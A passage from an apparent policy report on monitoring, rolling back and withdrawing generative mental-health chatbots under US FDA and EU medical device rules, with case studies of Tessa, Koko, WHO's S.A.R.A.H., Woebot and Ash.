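US hospitals and certain other facilities must report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices, but a charity that hears about problems with the chatbot on its website generally has no such duty. The reporting system also has few ways to record problems specific to AI. The American Hospital Association asked FDA to update the system to capture problems such as algorithmic instability, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

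Manufacturers have an incentive not to look for problems, because a company that screens every conversation will find dozens of cases and have to assess each one for reporting, while one that reads none can truthfully say it knows of no cases. Regulators should therefore not treat a low number of reports as evidence of safety unless they also know how the manufacturer searched.

### FDA's advisory committee in November 2025

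The FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a product much like the fictional chatbot. *FDA's 24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical prescription device that uses a language model to provide therapy to adults with major depression who are not seeing a therapist. The committee saw benefits, especially earlier care and better access in rural areas. It also saw risks from false statements, drift, bias and missed signs that a human therapist would have noticed.

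*FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records support for pre-release trials that use a stronger comparison than a waiting list, exclude few people, and measure how well participants function as well as their symptoms. Members also wanted manufacturers to measure how often a device misses a safety event, and to begin testing under clinicians' supervision. The Tessa and Therabot trials both used waiting lists, so neither would have met the first expectation.

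The committee said that monitoring after release should mirror the evidence from before release and follow trends over time. To compare the two periods, the fictional manufacturer would need to use the same depression questionnaire and the same definition of a harmful reply in both. Members also wanted clear ways for patients and clinicians to report adverse events, and information for the prescriber about how the patient uses the device. They wanted manufacturers to track possible overuse, which companies could miss if they count long sessions as success.

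Members were more worried about selling the device without a prescription, and even more worried about letting it diagnose people on its own. For users aged 21 and under, they asked for large trials and continuous clinician oversight.

The committee did not settle how often a manufacturer should retest a device that keeps changing. When one member asked, Miguel Amador of Complear Health replied that independent organisations should take part in monitoring, but the minutes record no interval. Nicholas Jacobson, one of Therabot's developers, said that developers must do the continuous testing themselves and that FDA should audit how they do it. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association warned that people often ignore frequent alerts, which is a good reason to choose an alarm limit carefully.

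Venable's *The Mind, the Machine, and the Model Drift* (2025) lists other open questions, including how to use labels to tell users about automatic changes. The law firm also reports a concern that companies might use FDA approval to defend against lawsuits while their products change in ways the agency never reviewed.

### Less evidence before release in return for more monitoring

The FDA's discussion paper asks whether the agency should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" if a manufacturer monitors its device more closely after release. Innolitics has argued for this since 2024. It says that a study before release tests one version of a product in one population, and that paying for it can bankrupt a company before the product earns anything. It adds that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted.

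The arithmetic partly supports this. With good screening, the manufacturer could detect a rate of one harmful conversation in 1,000 after about four days of real use, while ruling out that rate before release takes 3,000 test conversations with no harm. But about seven patients would have had harmful conversations in those four days, and the estimate depends on the screener recognising the harm.

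Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen told the advisory committee that manufacturers should analyse drift before authorisation, arguing that FDA too often approves products first and looks for problems later. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, doubted that an understaffed agency could monitor products that change constantly, and said that authorisation should require randomised trials.

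Comments on FDA's 2025 request about measuring AI devices in real use show how hard it would be to agree on monitoring requirements. MedTech Dive reports that AdvaMed, the device industry's trade group, opposed new "duplicative or prescriptive" requirements and wanted FDA to rely on existing quality rules. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association said that locked models may not need monitoring after release. That argument is weak when applied to chatbots, because a chatbot's users can change even if its model does not.

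The American Hospital Association and the American College of Surgeons wanted vendors to be responsible for monitoring after release. The hospital association asked FDA to require anything from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance, depending on risk. Some rural hospitals lack the staff for this work. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that AdvaMed, an industry group, thought FDA's powers before and after release were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted FDA to update its pathways.

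Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist who has a chronic illness, wrote that approval is "the starting line" for patients. He wanted companies to tell patients when a model changes and to test the model on diverse groups.

In its October 2026 letter *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked FDA to scale its expectations to risk and not to assume that a device is riskier because patients use it. For example, the Chamber considers a tool that provides information for a later clinical visit much less risky than one that recommends an immediate change of medication. That distinction is reasonable, but it does not help the fictional chatbot much, because users can act on its replies straight away.

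Accepting less evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterwards makes most sense for rare harms, which no affordable study before release could measure precisely. It makes much less sense for judging whether the treatment works. Depression often improves without treatment, and people who feel worse may stop using the app, so the remaining users' scores could look good even if the chatbot did nothing. Without a comparison group, monitoring cannot distinguish these effects from a benefit of the chatbot. Crisis detection also needs strong evidence before release, because people whose crises the chatbot misses may disappear from the data.

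FDA would also need the power to enforce monitoring. Lenz thinks the paper's ideas for control after release may require new legal authority. FDA can already order surveillance studies for some higher-risk devices and write monitoring into special controls for a new device type. If it accepted weaker evidence without using such powers, a manufacturer could get authorisation early and then cut the monitoring budget.

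## Rolling back or withdrawing a chatbot

Suppose the cumulative-sum alarm on the fictional chatbot goes off. Clinicians have confirmed several harmful generated replies, and nobody knows the cause. The manufacturer can switch off the generative component, return to the last version it tested, restrict who can use the chatbot, or withdraw it. It needs to prepare for each of these options before release.

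### Choosing how far to go back

Switching off the generative component is usually the best first step, because the manufacturer can do it before it understands the fault. Users keep the 500 approved replies if the scripted version still works. The mixed design also uses a language model to sort messages, so the manufacturer has to keep the old intent and crisis classifiers ready. It also has to decide what users see if the switch interrupts a generated conversation. Scripts also go out of date. A fixed reply that gave NEDA's helpline number would have been wrong once the charity closed the line in 2023. A monthly drill in which testers use the scripted version for an hour would find such errors.

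Returning to the last tested version makes sense when an upgrade caused the problem. The manufacturer needs the old prompts, filters and documents, a pinned model that the supplier still runs, and proof that the old version can read data saved by the new one. While it restores the old version, the manufacturer can run the scripted chatbot. It should not patch the faulty version's prompt as a stopgap, which OpenAI did with GPT-4o, because the edited prompt would create another untested version.

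If the problem is that the wrong people are using a chatbot, neither rolling it back nor withdrawing it removes the cause. If teenagers arrive through a charity's youth page, the manufacturer can ask the charity to take down the link or require users to sign in. Restricting access by place is easier, because an app can estimate a user's location but cannot check their age or diagnosis without accounts or a prescription. Fortune (2025) reported that after Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, people there who downloaded Ash, a generative therapy app, saw a message urging them to email their legislators.

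Withdrawal is appropriate when the scripted part is also unsafe, or when nobody can tell which component produced the harmful replies. The manufacturer needs prewritten messages to users and deployers, and a replacement page with crisis numbers.

### Stop thresholds and the person who acts

A stop threshold is a result that triggers one of these actions without further debate. The values here are illustrative.

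| Signal | Immediate action | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| One generated reply that encourages suicide or tells someone to stop a medicine | Switch off the generative component | Clinician on duty |
| Cumulative-sum score reaches three | Switch off the generative component | The software, automatically |
| Nightly tests start to fail after an upgrade | Return to the last tested version | Engineer on duty |
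| More than 2% of sampled users appear to be under 18 | Restrict access | Clinical safety lead |
| Neither crisis classifier is working | Withdraw the chatbot | Clinician or engineer on duty |

The manufacturer can act on a single harmful reply only for the worst kinds of harm, and on the rate of harmful conversations for everything else. Clinicians would confirm about four harmful conversations a month even at the original rate, so a rule that stopped the component after any harmful reply would shut it down nearly every week.

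Users lose much less from a shutdown on weak evidence if a scripted fallback can take over. Suppose an investigation takes three days. If the rate of harmful conversations really has risen to 50 a month, leaving the generative component on would expose about five more people to a harmful reply. In the same three days, users would ask about 500 unscripted questions, and at the Japanese cancer chatbot's rates the component would have answered about 180 of them. A false alarm would leave those 180 questions unanswered, whereas with no fallback it would turn away 5,000 conversations.

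The plan should name a person who can roll back or withdraw the chatbot, and a deputy. Tessa's failure and the GPT-4o update both came to a head over a weekend, so that person has to be reachable outside office hours and must not need approval from the sales or product team. One clinician can switch the component off, but the manufacturer should find the cause, retest and get a second signature before switching it back on. The deployer should also be able to switch it off itself.

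Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require something similar for high-risk systems, starting in August 2028 for medical devices. A human overseer must be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. For a chatbot, a blank screen may not be a safe state, because someone who has just typed that they want to die needs to see a helpline number.

### Corrections and recalls in the United States

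When a chatbot is a medical device, undoing a change can itself create legal duties. FDA defines a correction as an action such as repairing, modifying or adjusting a device without physically moving it elsewhere. A removal takes the device away from where people use it. Restoring an older version of a chatbot that runs on the manufacturer's servers is therefore a correction.

The federal regulation *Reports of corrections and removals* (eCFR) requires a manufacturer to report a correction made to reduce a risk to health, or to remedy a violation of the law that may present one. The deadline is ten working days after the manufacturer starts the correction, according to the industry site MedDeviceGuide.

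In eCFR's *Medical Devices; Reports of Corrections and Removals*, "risk to health" includes temporary or medically reversible harm as well as serious harm. If a generated reply gives bad advice about caffeine and a user sleeps poorly for a week, the manufacturer would probably not have to report the reply as a serious injury, but it might have to report switching off the component to prevent more such replies. The regulation exempts actions that improve performance or quality without reducing a risk to health, which gives a company a reason to describe a safety rollback as a return to an earlier version for a better user experience. An alarm log and clinicians' notes from the day before the rollback would make that explanation hard to defend.

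FDA's *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements* (2014) defines a recall as the correction or removal of a product that FDA considers to be in violation of the law, and against which it would take legal action such as seizure. Ron Brown, who led the agency's recall branch, stressed in a webinar that a violation is what separates a recall from an enhancement (Brown, in *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements*). A manufacturer does not have to recall a product just because it has released a better version. But if the fictional manufacturer had released free-text answers without the new 510(k) they needed, switching them off would probably be a recall. Companies usually carry out recalls voluntarily. FDA can order one if a company fails to recall a device that is a risk to health, though it rarely does.

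A rollback to the cleared version needs no new 510(k), but the manufacturer may still have to report it as a correction. If the original application described the scripted fallback, running on scripts would be a mode of the cleared device, and the manufacturer would not have to argue that the fallback was not a new change.

### Field safety corrective actions in the European Union

The EU term, "field safety corrective action", is narrower. Article 2 of the MDR limits it to action that a manufacturer takes for technical or medical reasons to prevent or reduce the risk of a serious incident. Correcting bad advice about caffeine would not normally meet that test, but correcting advice to stop an antidepressant would. Article 87 requires the manufacturer to report the action to the authorities before carrying it out, unless it has to act immediately. The manufacturer of a harmful chatbot should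 switch it off first and rely on this exception. Article 89 also requires the manufacturer to send users a field safety notice explaining the problem and what to do about it.

That notice is hard to deliver if people use the chatbot anonymously on a charity's website. The manufacturer could show it in the chat window, but a user who has already left would never see it.

The table applies both sets of rules to the fictional chatbot.

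| Manufacturer's action | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Switches off generated answers after one tells a user to stop an antidepressant | Reportable correction, and a recall if FDA finds a violation | Field safety corrective action |
| Switches off generated answers after advice that caused a week of poor sleep | Probably a reportable correction | Probably not a field safety corrective action |
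| Returns to the old version because the new one is slow | No report | No report |
| Goes back to scripts because the supplier retired the model | No report if there was no safety problem | No report if there was no safety problem |
| Closes the service to save money | No report as a correction | Six months' notice if closure could cause serious harm |

Article 10a, which the EU added to the MDR in 2024, normally requires a manufacturer to give six months' notice before it stops supplying a device if it can foresee a resulting risk of serious harm to patients. The manufacturer must notify the authorities and its direct customers, including the health institutions and professionals it supplies, but the article does not mention patients who use an app directly.

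These rules had little bearing on the documented withdrawals, because none of the products appears to have been an authorised device in the jurisdiction where its owner withdrew it. The owners decided for themselves when to withdraw their products and what to tell users.

### Withdrawals because of harm or the fear of it

Tessa is the only documented case here in which harmful replies to users led directly to a shutdown. Yara AI closed before any comparable public failure. *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that Joe Braidwood, a technology executive, launched it as a therapy platform in 2024 and shut it down after deciding it was too dangerous. The company had tried to train its chatbots with the help of mental-health experts. *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (Behavioral Health Business, 2025) quotes Braidwood as writing that AI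 becomes dangerous, "[n]ot just inadequate," the moment someone in crisis or with deep trauma reaches out.

His decision is notable because founders seldom close a product on these grounds. It is weak evidence of how often such products cause harm, since he gave a judgement about a type of user and published no error rate. The judgement also applies more to chatbots that compose their replies freely than to the mixed design, which sends people in crisis a fixed reply.

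### Koko's experiment with GPT-3

Koko is a non-profit service on which people support one another by message. In October 2022 it let its volunteers use GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to draft replies. The drafts went into about 30,000 messages for some 4,000 users, according to the AI Incident Database. Co-founder Rob Morris told Gizmodo that volunteers could edit, send or reject each draft.

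Morris described the results on Twitter on 6 January 2023, in a thread quoted in New England Psychologist's *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users*. People rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those humans wrote alone, and response times halved to well under a minute. Koko nevertheless dropped the feature "pretty quickly". Morris said that once people learned a machine had helped write the messages, "it didn't work. Simulated empathy feels weird, empty."

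The thread caused an outcry over consent. Morris then said that Koko had not paired people with GPT-3 without their knowledge. IFLScience pointed out that if everyone knew about the feature, it is unclear who later "learned" about it. Nobody has reported that a message injured anyone, so Koko belongs with neither the harmful products nor the commercial closures. Both of Koko's reported measures had improved, so a stop rule based on ratings or response times would not have stopped the feature. Morris stopped it because of how people reacted when they knew about it, which he could learn only by listening to them.

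### From Florence to S.A.R.A.H.

The World Health Organization (WHO) made the same kind of change as the fictional manufacturer. *Development of a Virtual Human for Supporting Tobacco Cessation* describes Florence, an on-screen virtual health worker that WHO launched in September 2020. Florence was built by the company Soul Machines and offered help with quitting tobacco in six languages. Its successor, S.A.R.A.H., launched on 2 April 2024 in eight languages. WHO (2024) announced that S.A.R.A.H. ran on generative AI "rather than a pre-set algorithm or script" and said this would make its answers more accurate.

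Sixteen days later, Bloomberg published a list of S.A.R.A.H.'s errors (Nix, 2024, *WHO unveiled a new AI-powered chatbot to provide basic health information*). The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021. When asked whether FDA had approved the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, it answered that the drug was still in trials, although FDA had approved it in January 2023. WHO had programmed the chatbot not to discuss specific drugs, so the answer was also out of scope. WHO had warned on its website that answers might not always be accurate.

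Outsiders later found more serious problems. In *AI chatbots for promoting healthy habits*, van Kolfschooten, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025) studied S.A.R.A.H. in early 2025 and found no evidence of active monitoring and no clear way to report harmful content. The chatbot advised users who mentioned suicide to seek clinical help but gave them no contact details, an omission that a single test conversation could reveal. Harrison, Tatton and colleagues (2026) report in *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice* that another team tested it with ten pieces of health misinformation and concluded that it could erode trust in WHO. Ten statements are too few to estimate an error rate.

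Harrison and colleagues report that S.A.R.A.H. was no longer active on WHO's website by January 2026. WHO now describes it on its *S.A.R.A.H* page as a research prototype that is not in active public deployment. The page gives no reason or date for the closure, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was due to errors, cost or the planned end of a project. Knowing the reason would help other public health bodies considering the same move from scripted to generated responses.

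### Woebot and Ash

Woebot Health told users in April 2025 that it would retire its app on 30 June (HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025). Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting FDA's requirements for authorisation (Aguilar, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, 2025). She pointed out that FDA had not told developers how to test products based on language models, and argued that AI was moving faster than the agency could regulate it (STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down*, 2025). The company kept nine people to work on a new product that would avoid FDA oversight.

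Her account is plausible, but generative AI cannot be the whole explanation. Aguilar notes that authorisation was already a problem before the company tried to add generative elements. Woebot had also left some UK services two years earlier. *Woebot Update*, from GroceryAid, a British charity for grocery workers, attributes its removal in March 2023 to "a change in its business focus". The app that closed was the scripted product, which had been used for years and tested in a randomised trial, and nobody had shown that it was unsafe.

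Slingshot AI withdrew its app Ash from the United Kingdom in January 2026. It told users it was concerned that the app did not comply with regulations, according to Aguilar (2026) in *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?*. Megan Coder, a board member of the Society for Digital Mental Health, gives a sympathetic timeline in which the app entered the UK in July 2025 and the company spent months talking to regulators. She attributes the withdrawal to regulatory ambiguity, "not a safety failure", and quotes the chief executive telling users, "There isn't a clear regulatory pathway for wellbeing products like ours".

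Aguilar, by contrast, thinks the UK leaves little room for apps to avoid device rules by claiming to be for wellness. A generative app clearly meets the functionality half of MHRA's test, so any remaining doubt is about whether Ash had a medical purpose. If it did, Slingshot could have followed the existing device rules, so the company's complaint is partly about the cost of complying. Neither account mentions an MHRA order or an injured user.

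### The cases compared

| Case and reason for stopping | What changed | Who noticed a problem | How long it took | Who decided | What users were left with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa, 2023: harm | Vendor added a generative feature to a scripted chatbot | Outside clinicians and a user with an eating disorder | Seven months from the first known complaint, under a day from the last | NEDA, the deployer | No chatbot, and a helpline that was closing |
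| Yara AI, 2025: feared harm | Nothing reported | Its co-founder | Launched in 2024, closed by November 2025 | Its co-founder | Not reported |
| Koko, 2022: users' reaction | Volunteers could use GPT-3 drafts | The company, then critics on Twitter | "Pretty quickly" | The company | Support written by people |
| S.A.R.A.H., by January 2026: no reason given | Generative AI replaced a script | Journalists and academics | Errors public after 16 days; inactive within 21 months | WHO, presumably | A web page about the project |
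| Woebot, 2025: cost of regulation | No harmful change reported | The company | About two months' notice | The founder | Downloadable conversations |
| Ash in the UK, 2026: regulation | No harmful change reported | The company, after talks with regulators | About six months on the market | The company | No app; many turned to general chatbots or nothing |

Withdrawals are a poor measure of harm. A count of closed apps would treat Woebot and Tessa alike, and would miss any product that keeps giving bad advice unnoticed. Outsiders found faults in Tessa and S.A.R.A.H. by typing ordinary questions, and there is no public evidence that either operator found them first.

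### What people lose when a chatbot closes

*Generic AI or Nothing* surveyed 393 UK adults who had used an AI wellbeing app in the 90 days before its withdrawal in January 2026. Coder attributes the same figures to Slingshot AI's survey of Ash users. When asked about their main source of support since the withdrawal, 27% named general-purpose AI, 26% said they had none, and 13% had moved to professional care. Of the 157 who used general AI for their mental health, 78% gave instant access as a reason and 74% gave cost. Sixty percent of all respondents said their access to support was worse.

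The maker has an interest in this result, and the people who answered the survey are probably those who miss the app most. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether anyone's health declined. Some of the 26% may no longer have needed support. But it is good evidence against assuming that users of a closed app will go to a therapist instead. If the fictional chatbot had 10,000 users who behaved the same way, about 2,700 would turn mainly to general chatbots, which have no fixed reply for a question about skipping tablets, and only 1,300 would reach a professional.

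This gives the manufacturer a strong reason to keep the scripted version running where it is safe, even if the generative component never comes back, but it doesn't justify leaving a harmful component switched on. Tessa's users were better off without its diet advice, though a working helpline would have helped them more.

### Handing users over

A planned closure leaves time to prepare people. When access to Woebot through the British charity Racing Welfare (2023) ended, users had 19 days' notice and were due two emails, one on the first day and a reminder five days before the end. They could download a transcript of their side of the conversations, and Woebot would delete all data a week after access ended. The charity acknowledged that the news might be distressing and gave the number of its own support line, staffed by trained counsellors at all hours. GroceryAid also offered a 24-hour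 helpline, but Woebot would delete its users' data on the day access ended, so anyone who wanted a copy had to ask beforehand.

The staffed lines matter more than the emails because they let people talk to someone that night. The fictional manufacturer should agree with each deployer in advance who will answer. If 1% of its 10,000 users called on the first day and each call took 20 minutes, the calls would take about 33 hours, a full day's work for at least four counsellors.

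A transcript should include both sides of the conversation so that a new therapist can see what advice the chatbot gave. The manufacturer also has to keep the logs it needs to investigate harmful replies, so it may keep some conversations after deleting the rest. It should tell users this in the closing message.

An emergency shutdown allows no notice, and the most urgent task is to reach people who have already received the wrong advice. Someone who followed it yesterday may still be skipping tablets after the component is switched off. The manufacturer should use its logs to find everyone who received a similar reply, tell them plainly that the advice was wrong, and have a clinician call those at most risk. The press accounts of Tessa's last weekend do not mention anyone contacting the people who had read its diet advice, and contacting them may have been impossible on an anonymous website.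 A manufacturer that releases a generative component without collecting any contact details is choosing to have no way of correcting its advice afterwards.
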